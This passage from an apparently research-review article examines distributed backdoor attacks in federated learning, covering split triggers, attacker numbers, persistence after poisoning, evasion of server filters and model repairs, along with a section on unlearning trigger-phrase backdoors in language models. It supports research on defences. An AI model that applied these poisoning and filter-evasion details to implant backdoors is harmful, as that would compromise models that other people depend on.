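| Design | Label after painting over A | Label after painting over B | Regions marked |
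|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches needed | Changes | Changes | Both |
| Either patch enough, same target | Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither |
| Different targets, A stronger | Changes to B's target | Stays the same | Only A |

TRIM's easiest case is therefore a trigger with two parts that are both required, and its hardest is two equally strong triggers with the same target. This may explain the good result for the distributed trigger, since Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that removing only some of its parts can change the label.

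The low ASR for two triggers is harder to interpret. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't say whether both triggers had the same target in that test. In a separate traffic-sign example, the triggers had different targets, and TRIM always found the same trigger first. According to the paper's main text, TRIM removes every marked region together, but according to the appendix, it removes only the first trigger it detects in each image. If it removes only one, the other could still cause an error, and the ASR would depend on whether the evaluation counts both targets.

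### When removing one trigger weakens the others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tests whether removing one planted trigger also disables the others, which none of these image experiments does. It used six language models with up to eight backdoors each, all triggered by three-word phrases. Training one model to ignore the phrase that switched its output to German also disabled the phrase for French. The same training without any trigger phrase left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect.

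The effect was strongest when removing the two backdoors changed the model's internal responses in similar ways. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues caution that all their triggers had the same form, so the models may have partly learned to ignore any odd three-word phrase.

The image results are consistent with this account. ANP removed most of the ten triggers when they shared a target and few when they didn't, which suggests that triggers with the same target rely on some of the same neurons. But the stripes survived much better than the other nine even when all ten shared a target, so a shared target doesn't guarantee that ANP will remove a trigger. Removing one trigger should weaken another if both depend on the same internal features, as similar patterns with the same target probably do. If the model recognises them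 through different features, the defender has to remove each one, and the same would apply to parts of a split trigger that the model has learned to recognise separately.

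## Triggers split among participants in federated learning: early reports and an audit of them

In federated learning, an attacker who controls several participants can give each of them a different part of the trigger. Since 2020, researchers have reported that this makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to filter out. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they usually compared several malicious participants, each using part of the trigger, with a single malicious participant using all of it.

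### The original attack

Xie and colleagues tested their distributed backdoor attack (DBA) on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and LOAN, a set of 1.8 million loan records. They divided the images unevenly among 100 participants and divided the loan records by US state among 51 participants. Each round involved ten participants.

The image trigger was four short white bars near the top left corner. Each of four malicious participants added one bar to some of its images and gave those images the target label. On the LOAN dataset, three malicious participants each altered two of the trigger's six features. For comparison, Xie and colleagues had a single malicious participant train on the complete trigger, which they then used to test both attacks.

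In the "multiple-shot" attack, the malicious participants submit poisoned updates in every round. In the "single-shot" attack, each submits one poisoned update, enlarged to outweigh the honest ones, and only honest participants train after that.

With multiple-shot poisoning, DBA had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the single attacker on all four datasets. The complete trigger also worked better than any single part, although no participant had trained on it. With single-shot poisoning, both attacks started with a high ASR, but 50 rounds later DBA still succeeded on 89% of MNIST images and the single attacker on 21%.

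DBA did poorly in some conditions. Its ASR was low when the parts lay in the four corners of the image. Xie and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers, which combine nearby pixels, can't detect such distant parts as one trigger. A trigger over the middle of the image, where the main object usually is, was also harder to implant. On LOAN, the ASR after 20 rounds was 86% for a trigger made of features that matter little to the prediction and 0% for one made of important features.

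### DBA against RFA and FoolsGold

Xie and colleagues also ran multiple-shot attacks against two defences, RFA and FoolsGold. RFA replaces the average of the updates with their approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so a few extreme updates can't move it far. FoolsGold penalises similar updates.

Against the RFA defence on Tiny-ImageNet, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) succeeded, while the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds. DBA also did much better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on LOAN the single attacker needed over 20 more rounds to catch up. Against the FoolsGold defence on MNIST, DBA reached an attack success rate of 91.6% by round 30, when the single attacker's rate was 2.9%.

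To explain these results, Xie and colleagues measured how far each malicious update lay from RFA's median and how much weight FoolsGold gave it:

| Dataset | RFA distance, each DBA attacker | RFA distance, single attacker | FoolsGold weight, all DBA attackers | FoolsGold weight, single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAN | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.03 to 1.48 | 2.57 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
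| CIFAR-10 | 148 to 175 | 196 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43 to 397 | 431 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

The MNIST weights don't support the claim that splitting the trigger evades FoolsGold. FoolsGold gave the single attacker a weight of 1 and each of the four DBA attackers almost exactly the same, so it filtered out neither attack and DBA had four times the total weight. Xie and colleagues attribute DBA's success to this larger total. On CIFAR-10, three of the four DBA attackers had weights between 0.26 and 0.37, well below the single attacker's 0.79. FoolsGold therefore penalised most of them more heavily, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their shared target label.

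A lone attacker is also the wrong comparison for FoolsGold, which detects attackers by how similar their updates are to each other. A better test would use four attackers who each have the complete trigger.

The RFA distances have a similar problem, because the malicious updates affect where the median lies. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If one of ten numbers is extremely high, the median lies just above the middle of the other nine, but if four are extremely high, it lies near the top of the other six. DBA's updates may therefore be closer to the median partly because there are more of them. On LOAN, the difference in distance is under 0.1, while the individual measurements vary by about 0.5.

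The same imbalance affects Xie and colleagues' tests of Multi-Krum and Bulyan, a stricter filter built on Krum. The single attacker failed against both on every dataset. DBA, with three or four attackers, succeeded against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but against Bulyan only on CIFAR-10.

Xie and colleagues offer another explanation, based on heatmaps, which show the areas of an image that influence the prediction. For a handwritten 4, no single part of the trigger changed the prediction, and most of the heatmaps looked like the clean image's. The complete trigger changed the prediction to 2, and the heatmap highlighted the trigger. They take this as evidence that DBA is stealthy. But RFA and FoolsGold examine updates rather than images, so the heatmaps can't explain why DBA got past them.

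### What else changes with the number of attackers

Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by keeping the total number of altered pixels about the same. Suppose a single attacker adds a trigger of 16 pixels to 100 images, while four attackers each add a part of 4 pixels to 100 images of their own:

| | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, one part each |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | 1,600 | 1,600 |
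| Poisoned images | 100 | 400 |
| Malicious updates among ten | 1 | 4 |
| Share of the average | 10% | 40% |

If the four attackers do better, the reason could be splitting the trigger or the additional images, updates and weight. Lian and colleagues therefore call the comparison confounded. To isolate the effect of the split, researchers would have to compare four attackers who each have the complete trigger with four who each have one part.

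Even then, the two groups can't match in both the number of images they poison and the number of pixels they alter. If both groups poison 400 images, the group with the complete trigger alters four times as many pixels. If both alter 1,600 pixels, that group can poison only 100 images. Lian and colleagues ask researchers to state which quantity they matched.

An appendix to the DBA paper comes closer to a fair comparison. Xie and colleagues let the single attacker submit as many enlarged updates as the DBA attackers did together, with a third or a quarter of the poisoned examples in each. When they reduced the poisoned examples by poisoning a smaller share of each training batch, DBA did better on LOAN and MNIST, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they reduced them by giving the single attacker less data for each update, DBA lasted longer.

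Xie and colleagues say this test isn't totally fair either, because the single attacker acts several times and each DBA attacker only once. That objection matters when measuring how often one participant can attack without being caught. But using equal numbers of updates is a better way to test the effect of splitting the trigger, and when the numbers were equal, DBA's advantage was no longer consistent.

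### All combinations of the parts

Later attacks changed how the participants share the trigger. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the designers of EX-RAY) presents the "full combination" attack, FCBA, which gives each malicious participant a different incomplete set of the trigger's parts. Four parts form 14 such sets, so the attack uses 14 malicious participants. The idea is that a model that has seen the parts in many combinations learns the whole pattern better and forgets it more slowly.

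Each participant submits one enlarged update. The table gives the ASR after 120 further rounds with only honest participants. The GTSRB experiment used 16 of the 43 traffic-sign classes.

| Dataset | FCBA | DBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GTSRB | 57.8% | 1.0% |

Liu and colleagues also matched the total number of altered pixels in the two attacks. FCBA has 14 attackers, whose images carry two trigger parts on average, while DBA has four, whose images carry only one. To compensate, they put seven times as many poisoned images into each DBA attacker's batches. This gave DBA about twice as many poisoned images overall, but only four enlarged updates to FCBA's 14. It is hard to say which attack this favours.

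Liu and colleagues checked whether the extra rounds of poisoning could explain FCBA's advantage. One control spread DBA's poisoning over 14 rounds with the same four attackers, and another used 14 attackers over 14 rounds. The extra rounds made DBA last longer, but the effect of the extra attackers was uncertain. The researchers conclude that the combinations also help. Neither control gave the attackers the complete trigger, so the experiment compares two ways of dividing a trigger but can't show whether dividing it works better than keeping it whole.

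The FCBA paper claims that the attack withstands most defences, but it tested only one kind, in which the server limits the length of each update and adds noise. A tighter limit weakened the backdoor and hardly affected clean accuracy, which suggests that this defence was partly effective. Stronger noise reduced both the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

### Overlapping parts, adaptive parts and networks without a server

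SSRDBA, an attack from 2025, gives the participants overlapping shares of the trigger in case some are never selected or refuse to cooperate. With four parts in a ring, for example, four participants could hold parts 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. Any three of them cover the whole trigger. In general, if n participants each hold m neighbouring parts, any n − m + 1 of them are enough, because every part has m holders and at most m − 1 participants are missing.

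According to Lian and colleagues, the SSRDBA experiments use the same trigger size for SSRDBA and DBA. The number of attackers differs, with 12 or 16 for DBA and seven or nine for SSRDBA. A good result for SSRDBA therefore can't come from having more attackers, but it still doesn't show how overlapping shares compare with the complete trigger.

SADBA, also from 2025, adapts the trigger parts and the local training to the model. Lian and colleagues report that its objective accounts for activation clustering and Neural Cleanse, but that the paper has no comprehensive test of defences. The paper gives the share of participants the attacker needs to control, which doesn't reveal how many take part in a given round. It also describes the setting inconsistently, first with 500 participants and then with a server that selects ten from 100.

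*DBA-DFL* (2025) applies DBA to decentralised federated learning, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server. Its experiments show that the attack's success depends on where the attackers sit in the network. Since attackers usually can't choose their positions, the paper proposes that they first work out the network's structure and then adapt the attack to it. Lian and colleagues report that the experiments used 40 participants, ten of them malicious, connected in rings, grids and related structures. They consider the effect of position well supported for those networks because the experiments varied position directly.

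### An audit of nineteen studies

Lian and colleagues examined whether the literature as a whole supports the claims for distributed backdoors. On 5 and 6 November 2026, they searched IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Web of Science for "federated" together with "distributed backdoor", "collusive backdoor", "collaborative backdoor" or "split trigger". The search returned 86 records, or 49 without duplicates, and 26 of those were relevant reports of attacks. After merging versions of the same work and excluding reports they couldn't get in full, they had 15 studies. They found four more by following citations and searching for attacks by name.

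For each of the 19 studies, they recorded:

- what the attackers divide among themselves
- whether they poison data, manipulate updates or both
- how malicious participants enter a round
- whether there is a server
- how long the researchers measured the backdoor after the poisoning stopped
- which defences they tested

Fourteen studies evaluate a trigger that is split among participants. In the other five, several attackers cooperate but do not clearly divide a trigger among themselves. For instance, they may plant different triggers with different targets.

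None of the 19 studies compares a split trigger with the complete trigger while keeping the attackers the same. A study of attacks on graph classifiers comes closest. It found that single parts could work as well as the complete trigger, even in a model that had learned the complete trigger from one attacker. But that study also changed the number of attackers, comparing one with two or three. Only that study and the DBA paper report the ASR of single parts, and none of the 19 reports it for every subset of parts. These studies therefore provide little evidence on whether the model learns one combined trigger or several separate ones.

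Claims about defences have the same weakness. Xie and colleagues tested both split and complete triggers against RFA and FoolsGold, though with different numbers of attackers. The other studies tested only their own attack, so a defence that failed against the split trigger might have failed against the complete trigger too.

### Success during poisoning and persistence afterwards

A high ASR in a round with malicious participants shows that the attacker can keep a backdoor working by renewing it. Lian and colleagues call this exposure. They reserve "persistence" for the ASR after a stated number of rounds in which only honest participants train:

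ASR-t = the ASR of the complete trigger t rounds after the last malicious update

Once a defender has discovered and excluded the malicious participants, ordinary training may be enough to remove a backdoor that fades within 20 honest rounds, but the defender needs to repair the model if the backdoor survives 120.

Twelve of the 19 studies report no period of purely honest training, including nine of the 14 that evaluate a split trigger. SATA, one of the other five, links each attacker's part of the trigger with the other parts during local training. Its attack success rate was 86.7% after 100 honest rounds, but this is the best of three runs, so a typical run may have a lower rate.

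A backdoor can persist without a split trigger. In CoBA, the attackers all use one complete trigger, optimise it jointly and limit how far their models drift from the shared one. CoBA's attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 60% for 100 rounds of honest training. The figures for SATA and CoBA don't show which attack lasts longer, because the studies used different numbers of attackers and different schedules.

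To show that splitting makes a backdoor last longer, researchers would also need to compare split attacks with the best single-attacker methods, such as Neurotoxin, which avoids the weights that honest training changes most. Lian and colleagues found no study that compares a distributed attack with Neurotoxin or two similar methods on the same schedule. DBA's four enlarged updates outlasted one on MNIST (89% against 21%), but this result doesn't show how much the split contributed.

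### Fifteen papers that use DBA as a test

Researchers often include DBA when they evaluate a new defence or attack. Lian and colleagues examined 15 peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 that do so, 11 on defences and four on attacks. Four don't report how many participants run DBA, and eight don't report whether those participants join every round or only when selected. Only one reports whether these participants enlarge their updates. Without these details, readers can't tell how strong an attack a defence withstood.

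One of the 15 papers deliberately runs a complete-trigger attack with as many attackers as DBA uses, and three others happen to include one. Some of the missing evidence may therefore already be published, although none of the four papers presents it as a comparison with DBA.

None of the papers tests single parts of the trigger either. This often makes little difference, because a part that still activates the backdoor on its own will probably also do so within the complete trigger. It matters more for repairs such as unlearning, which could disable the complete trigger but leave a single part working.

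### BackFed's comparison with equal numbers of attackers

BackFed, a 2025 benchmark, runs many federated backdoor attacks under common conditions, with the same share of malicious participants in each. Lian and colleagues report that the split trigger (DBA) did worse than the complete one in this comparison. BackFed attributes DBA's weakness to the random selection of participants, because its attackers no longer take part at the same time.

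In Xie and colleagues' multiple-shot experiments on images, all four attackers joined every round. If a server instead picks ten of 100 participants at random each round, it will pick all four attackers together only about once in 18,700 rounds, and in about 65% of rounds it will pick none of them. Each attacker is picked once every ten rounds on average, and honest updates can weaken its part of the backdoor in between.

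The BackFed result contradicts the claim that splitting a trigger is generally better for the attacker. It doesn't measure the effect of splitting precisely, because the split attack uses the same number of attackers but puts only part of the trigger in each poisoned image, which weakens the signal in each one.

### Limits of the audit

The database search relies on four phrases, so it could miss studies that describe cooperation between attackers in different terms. Following citations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lian and colleagues also couldn't get the full text of eight relevant reports, one of which might contain the comparison they found missing.

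They used language models to help screen the records and extract data. They checked every decision to include a study and every extracted value against the original source, but no second person independently repeated the first round of screening. They could have missed a relevant study that the software wrongly rejected then.

The 15 later papers are only a selection. Lian and colleagues started from defences and attacks that researchers often use for comparison, added keyword searches, and kept the papers from major conferences that ran DBA. The proportions may differ in less prominent work. "Not reported" means only that the paper omits a detail, which the researchers may have handled properly in their code.

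The audit relies on published results and didn't rerun the 19 attacks. It shows that the evidence for splitting is confounded, but the claim could still be true, so Lian and colleagues ran the missing comparison themselves.

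## An experiment that separates the split from the number of attackers

Unlike earlier studies, the experiment by Lian and colleagues included a group of four attackers who all use the complete trigger. They included it to separate the effect of splitting a trigger from the effect of adding attackers. They compared the groups in 875 simulated training runs.

### The groups of attackers

In the main runs, 100 participants held uneven shares of an image dataset, and the server averaged ten updates per round with equal weights. Lian and colleagues used the same trigger as the DBA paper, four short bars near the top left corner. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutional layers, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), and ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10.

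The table shows each group's attacker budget as a share of the budget used by four attackers with the complete trigger. The last row is a control.

| Group | Malicious updates | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, complete trigger | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Four attackers, complete trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four attackers, one part each | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Four attackers, two overlapping parts each | 100% | 100% | 50% |
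| Four attackers, complete trigger on fewer images | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of adding attackers, along with their updates and images. The difference between the second and third measures the effect of splitting the trigger among the same attackers. The overlapping parts show whether redundancy helps.

Each part has only a quarter of the trigger's pixels, so four attackers with one part each can't match four attackers with the complete trigger in both the number of poisoned images and the total number of trigger pixels. The control group therefore matches the number of pixels instead of the number of images.

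All groups in a comparison have the same participants, the same data and the same sequence of random selections, so a lucky draw doesn't favour one of them. Lian and colleagues ran each comparison with five random seeds. In the main version, the server selects attackers at random, like any other participant, for 200 rounds. Over those rounds, four attackers submit about 80 updates in total. In a second version, the attackers take part in each of 20 rounds, which also gives 80 updates. Afterwards the attackers leave and honest participants train for another 100 rounds. Lian and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) of all 15 combinations of the four parts.

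### Adding attackers

These are the average ASRs of the complete trigger with random selection and no defence. The first figure in each cell was measured when the poisoning ended, and the second 100 honest rounds later.

| Dataset and network | One attacker, complete trigger | Four, complete trigger | Four, one part each | Four, two parts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7 / 81.6 | 99.3 / 97.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
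| MNIST, CNN | 41.5 / 18.4 | 92.0 / 67.3 | 36.0 / 29.0 | 78.8 / 64.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9 / 62.3 | 97.8 / 96.1 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 99.9 / 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9 / 19.0 | 94.4 / 79.3 | 40.6 / 25.3 | 94.3 / 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2 | 87.0 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 43.6 | 88.4 / 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 / 23.7 | 81.1 / 60.8 | 75.4 / 44.3 | 82.4 / 58.8 |

In the ResNet-18 row, the extra attackers account for the whole gain over a single attacker. One attacker with the complete trigger reached 51.5%, four with the complete trigger reached 87.0%, and four with parts reached 86.4%. The usual comparison leaves out the second of these results, which makes the gain of 35 points look like an effect of splitting.

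Adding attackers raised the ASR in every seed of all 30 settings that Lian and colleagues measured. The average gain in each setting ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one. With four attackers, the largest gain was 64.6 points. The smallest gain came from an MLP on MNIST, where a single attacker already succeeded about 92% of the time, so there was little room for an increase.

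### Splitting the trigger among the same attackers

Splitting had a smaller effect, sometimes raising the ASR and sometimes lowering it. Lian and colleagues report that when both groups had the same chance to tune their training, splitting changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points on average. That range includes triggers with widely separated parts. With the compact trigger from the DBA paper, the range was −16.5 to +12.5 points.

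On the small CNNs, splitting seemed to do far more damage, lowering the ASR by as much as 56 points. This was because Lian and colleagues had the attackers train on their own data only as long as four attackers with the complete trigger needed to reach 90%, which was often too short for the weaker signal of a single part. The split backdoor worked almost perfectly in some seeds and hardly at all in others, so the average of 36% on MNIST doesn't represent a typical run.

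When the attackers trained for longer, the disadvantage disappeared. On Fashion-MNIST, the split trigger was 0.8 points ahead after the poisoning and 4.9 points ahead after the honest rounds. On MNIST, it was 1.6 and 8.7 points ahead, though the second figure averages seeds that ranged from 22 points behind to 21 ahead. The pattern is similar to that in the earlier linear-regression calculation, where separate training hurt weak parts and helped strong ones.

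The claim that both triggers were tuned equally is weaker for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, Lian and colleagues tuned the local training only for the complete trigger and reused the setting for the split trigger, although it was already the longest training they tried.

The result also depends on whether the comparison matches poisoned images or trigger pixels. When the poisoning ended, the compact split on ResNet-18 was 0.6 points behind the complete trigger with equal numbers of poisoned images, but 5.8 points ahead with equal numbers of trigger pixels. Matching the images seems more realistic, because an attacker who controls a participant's data can put the complete trigger in as many images as the split attack would poison. By the end of the honest rounds, the compact split had no clear advantage with either match.

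*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) kept the complete trigger the same size in both attacks, and the split attack did much worse. Without a defence, its ASR over the last 30 rounds of poisoning averaged 38% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for the attack that used the complete trigger. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, the split attack averaged 0.2% and the other 65%.

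Dao and colleagues blame random selection, and Lian and colleagues' second version lets us check this. When all four attackers joined every round, the split's deficit after 100 honest rounds fell from 9.6 to 6.0 points on ResNet-18 and from 16.5 to 7.7 on VGG-11. Random selection may therefore explain part of the deficit, but the split still did worse when all the attackers took part. The near-zero result on FEMNIST looks more like the failures on Lian and colleagues' small CNNs, and longer local training might have prevented it.

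Overlapping parts helped the attackers more consistently. On CIFAR-10 with random selection, attackers with two parts each kept 13 to 14 points more ASR after the honest rounds than attackers with one. They did about as well as attackers with the complete trigger while using half as many trigger pixels.

Lian and colleagues also tested the 14 incomplete combinations of parts that Liu and colleagues use in FCBA. With 14 attackers, the ASR was higher with the combinations than with the complete trigger, by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 after the honest rounds and by 1.9 points on Fashion-MNIST. Increasing the number of attackers from one to 14 raised the ASR by 58 points in the first setting and 83 points in the second.

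### Repeating the original single-shot attack

In DBA's best-known result, each malicious participant submitted one enlarged update, and the resulting backdoor lasted longer than a single attacker's. Lian and colleagues repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They matched the effective enlargement of the updates but kept their own training settings, so their experiment is only a partial replication.

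All the groups reached an ASR of 90% to 98% after the last malicious update. A hundred honest rounds later, four attackers with parts were 8.5 points ahead of one attacker who had submitted once. This reproduces the reported advantage. However, four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of the same lone attacker. (Both averages cover four seeds, because the lone attacker's run failed in the fifth.)

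Lian and colleagues then let one attacker with the complete trigger submit four times. This attacker finished 6.1 points behind the four attackers who each had the complete trigger. The four who split the trigger finished 12.8 points behind that group, so they did worse than the single attacker. Xie and colleagues got a similar result on CIFAR-10 in one version of their appendix test, where the single attacker submitted as many updates as the DBA attackers.

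### What the model learns from separate parts

Split and complete triggers differed most in how the trained models responded to single parts. Lian and colleagues classified 60 models per group using their thresholds of 80% for success and 20% for failure. The last column gives the median ratio of the best single part's ASR to the complete trigger's ASR, over the models in which the complete trigger succeeded at least half the time.

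| Trigger in training | All parts required | Partial composition | One part enough | Not implanted | Best part / complete trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 57 | 0 | 3 | 0.19 |
| One part per attacker | 0 | 24 | 19 | 17 | 0.86 |
| Two parts per attacker | 0 | 51 | 5 | 4 | 0.62 |

If the complete trigger succeeds 90% of the time, the best single part succeeds about 77% of the time after split training (a ratio of 0.86) and about 17% of the time after training on the complete trigger (a ratio of 0.19). Split training therefore plants several triggers that partly work alone, rather than one trigger that needs its parts together.

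At least one part reached 80% by itself in 19 of the 60 split-trained models, so Xie and colleagues' heatmaps of a single handwritten 4 are weak evidence about the parts.

No model in any group needed all four parts, even when every trigger in its training data was complete. We would expect this from the linear classifier described earlier. Unlike Vu and colleagues, the attackers here didn't add correctly labelled images with incomplete triggers, so the result doesn't show whether adding them could make every part necessary.

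### Moving the parts apart

DBA's four bars lie only a few pixels apart. Lian and colleagues moved the same bars to the corners of the image and repeated the comparison. The table shows how many points higher or lower the split trigger scored than the complete trigger with the same attackers and layout, both when the poisoning ended and after 100 honest rounds.

| Dataset and network | Compact layout | Corner layout |
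|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 / −9.6 | +7.1 / +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 / −16.5 | +5.8 / +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.2 / −7.0 | +6.8 / +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.2 / −1.3 | +1.5 / +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.2 / +0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | −53.8 / −54.0 | −62.9 / −48.4 |
| MNIST, CNN | −56.1 / −38.3 | −63.0 / −35.1 |

In the first four rows, the corner split beat the complete trigger in every seed. Lian and colleagues count these rows as three datasets, but greyscale CIFAR-10 is just CIFAR-10 with the colour removed, so it isn't an independent set of images. The greyscale results do show that the effect doesn't depend on colour. The gain on GTSRB is small.

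With ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, every group exceeded 99%, so those results can't show a difference between the layouts. The CNN results come from the short local training that had already limited the compact split, and Lian and colleagues didn't repeat the corner test with longer training.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the bars to the corners gained the complete trigger only 2.3 points after the honest rounds, compared with 28.5 for the split trigger. So the corners aren't simply a better place for any trigger. In an intermediate layout, with the bars eight pixels apart, the split trigger led the complete one by 3.8 points. But moving the bars to the corners changes their distance from both each other and the edge, so the experiment can't show which distance matters.

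The corner result conflicts with the low ASR that Xie and colleagues found for parts in the corners. Their explanation, that convolutional layers can't combine such distant parts, fits poorly with models that respond strongly to single parts, because combining parts matters less in such models. The type of update could also matter. Xie and colleagues used single, enlarged updates, while Lian and colleagues used ordinary updates over many rounds and tested enlarged ones only with the compact layout. Lian and colleagues don't discuss the conflict, and resolving it would require testing the corner layout with enlarged updates.

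### Filters on the server

Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison with four defences on the server. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at the end of the poisoning. "Accepted" is the share of malicious updates that the defence let into the average.

| Defence | ASR, complete trigger | ASR, split trigger | Accepted, complete trigger | Accepted, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
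| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |

Splitting the trigger didn't help the attackers get past any of these defences. Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust each accepted a slightly smaller share of the split updates. On the small CNNs, FLAME instead accepted about three or four percentage points more of them, but all three kept the ASR below 3% for every group.

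Dao and colleagues' benchmark had a similar result with different detectors. On CIFAR-10, FLAME recognised 36% of malicious updates from the split attack and 12% from the complete-trigger attack. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a harmless test task in the model to expose malicious updates, recognised 100% from the split attack and 67% from the complete-trigger attack. The other four detectors recognised either a similar share for both attacks or a higher share for the split attack.

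Under FoolsGold, Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 23% for the split trigger and 87% for the complete one, even though splitting should help most against this filter, because attackers with different parts should submit less similar updates. Splitting may still have made the updates less similar, since these figures don't show how much weight FoolsGold gave the malicious updates, but any such benefit was too small to make the split attack the stronger one.

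Lian and colleagues tested the filters only with the compact layout. Splitting the trigger gave no advantage in that layout on CIFAR-10, even without a defence, so the filters still need to be tested against triggers with parts in the corners.

### Repairing the finished model

A repair might disable the complete trigger but miss a part that works on its own. To check for this, Lian and colleagues repaired 30 CIFAR-10 models with fine-pruning, ordinary fine-tuning and the unlearning step of Neural Cleanse, using 100 clean images for each repair.

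Fine-pruning and fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by about five points and left the backdoors almost intact. For the corner split, the full fine-pruning method, which includes fine-tuning after the pruning, reduced the ASR only from 92.7% to 92.3%. The defences failed against both complete and split triggers, so the split can't be the cause.

Neural Cleanse did better, at a cost of about six to ten points of clean accuracy:

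| Network and layout | Trigger in training | ASR before | ASR after | Best single part after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact | Complete | 87.0% | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, compact | Split | 86.4% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| VGG-11, compact | Complete | 81.1% | 27.7% | 5.0% |
| VGG-11, compact | Split | 75.4% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-18, corners | Complete | 85.7% | 35.4% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-18, corners | Split | 92.7% | 58.4% | 11.2% |

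Lian and colleagues had defined a missed part as one that still succeeds at least 50% of the time after the complete trigger has dropped below 20%. No model had such a part. VGG-11 came closest, because its best single part was slightly more effective after the repair than the complete trigger, but that part was still a weak attack, with a 23% success rate.

In the corner layout, the split backdoor kept an ASR of 58.4% and the complete one 35.4%. The split backdoor's ASR was higher in every seed, by 13 to 48 points, although it had started only 7 points higher. The search recovered a pattern that worked on 99% of images in all 30 models, so it wasn't obviously at fault, but training the model to ignore that pattern didn't remove enough of the original backdoor. One possibility is that the recovered pattern resembled some of the parts and left the model's response to the others partly intact,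 but Lian and colleagues leave the cause open.

The corner result also shows why testing single parts can't replace testing the complete trigger. After the repair, all four parts together still worked on more than half the images, but the best single part succeeded only 11% of the time. Testing only single parts would therefore have suggested that the backdoor was gone.

### How strong the evidence is

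The paper is a preprint, and some of its conclusions have stronger support than others. Lian and colleagues planned 510 of the 875 runs and fixed their settings in advance. Corrected runs later replaced 20 of these that failed, all with FLAME on ResNet-18. The finding about adding attackers comes mainly from the planned runs and held in every seed. The corner layout, the repairs, the longer local training and the single-shot replication come from the other 365 runs, which Lian and colleagues added after they knew the main results and describe as exploratory.

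With only five seeds, the results could also agree by chance. If splitting made no difference, each seed would be equally likely to favour either group, and all five would agree 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time. Agreement in one setting is therefore only moderate evidence, and the settings aren't independent. The corner result is somewhat more credible because it appeared with two networks on CIFAR-10 and again on GTSRB. The repair result for corners comes from only one network and one dataset.

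The defence results can be sensitive to coding errors. The first version of the code mistakenly passed some of the networks' internal statistics through the filters. After the correction, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from about 26% to about 60%.

The experiments cover patches in image classification, with four parts and either four or 14 attackers. They don't cover triggers in text or graphs, or attackers who adapt the trigger to the model during training. Lian and colleagues also tried Neurotoxin, a single-attacker method designed to make backdoors last, but their adaptation did worse than the plain attack. They think their version may fall short of the original, so the comparison with the best single attackers is unresolved.

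### Reading an evaluation of a defence

Lian and colleagues end with a checklist for researchers who report such experiments. It also works for readers who want to know what a defence has withstood:

1. Find the ASR without the defence first. In Dao and colleagues' FEMNIST tests, the split trigger had an ASR of at most 0.3% under all eight aggregation methods they tried. That looks like a success for the seven defences among them, but the eighth was plain averaging, where the ASR was 0.2%.
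2. Look for the number of attackers in each round, and for the updates and poisoned images they contributed. The share of malicious participants in the whole population isn't enough, because the server may rarely select them.
3. Check whether the same attackers also used the complete trigger, in the same layout and against the same defence. Without that comparison, a high ASR may come from the number of attackers. The paper should also state whether it matched the poisoned images or the trigger pixels.
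4. Note where the parts lie and how long the attackers trained locally. A defence that stops DBA's compact trigger may have faced the easiest version of the attack.
5. For a filter, look at the share of malicious updates it accepted. A low ASR can also mean that the attack was weak.
6. For a repair, look for the ASR of single parts and of larger incomplete sets as well as the complete trigger, all measured after the repair.
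7. Compare clean accuracy at the same points in training as the ASR. A defence that ruins the model can produce a low ASR too.
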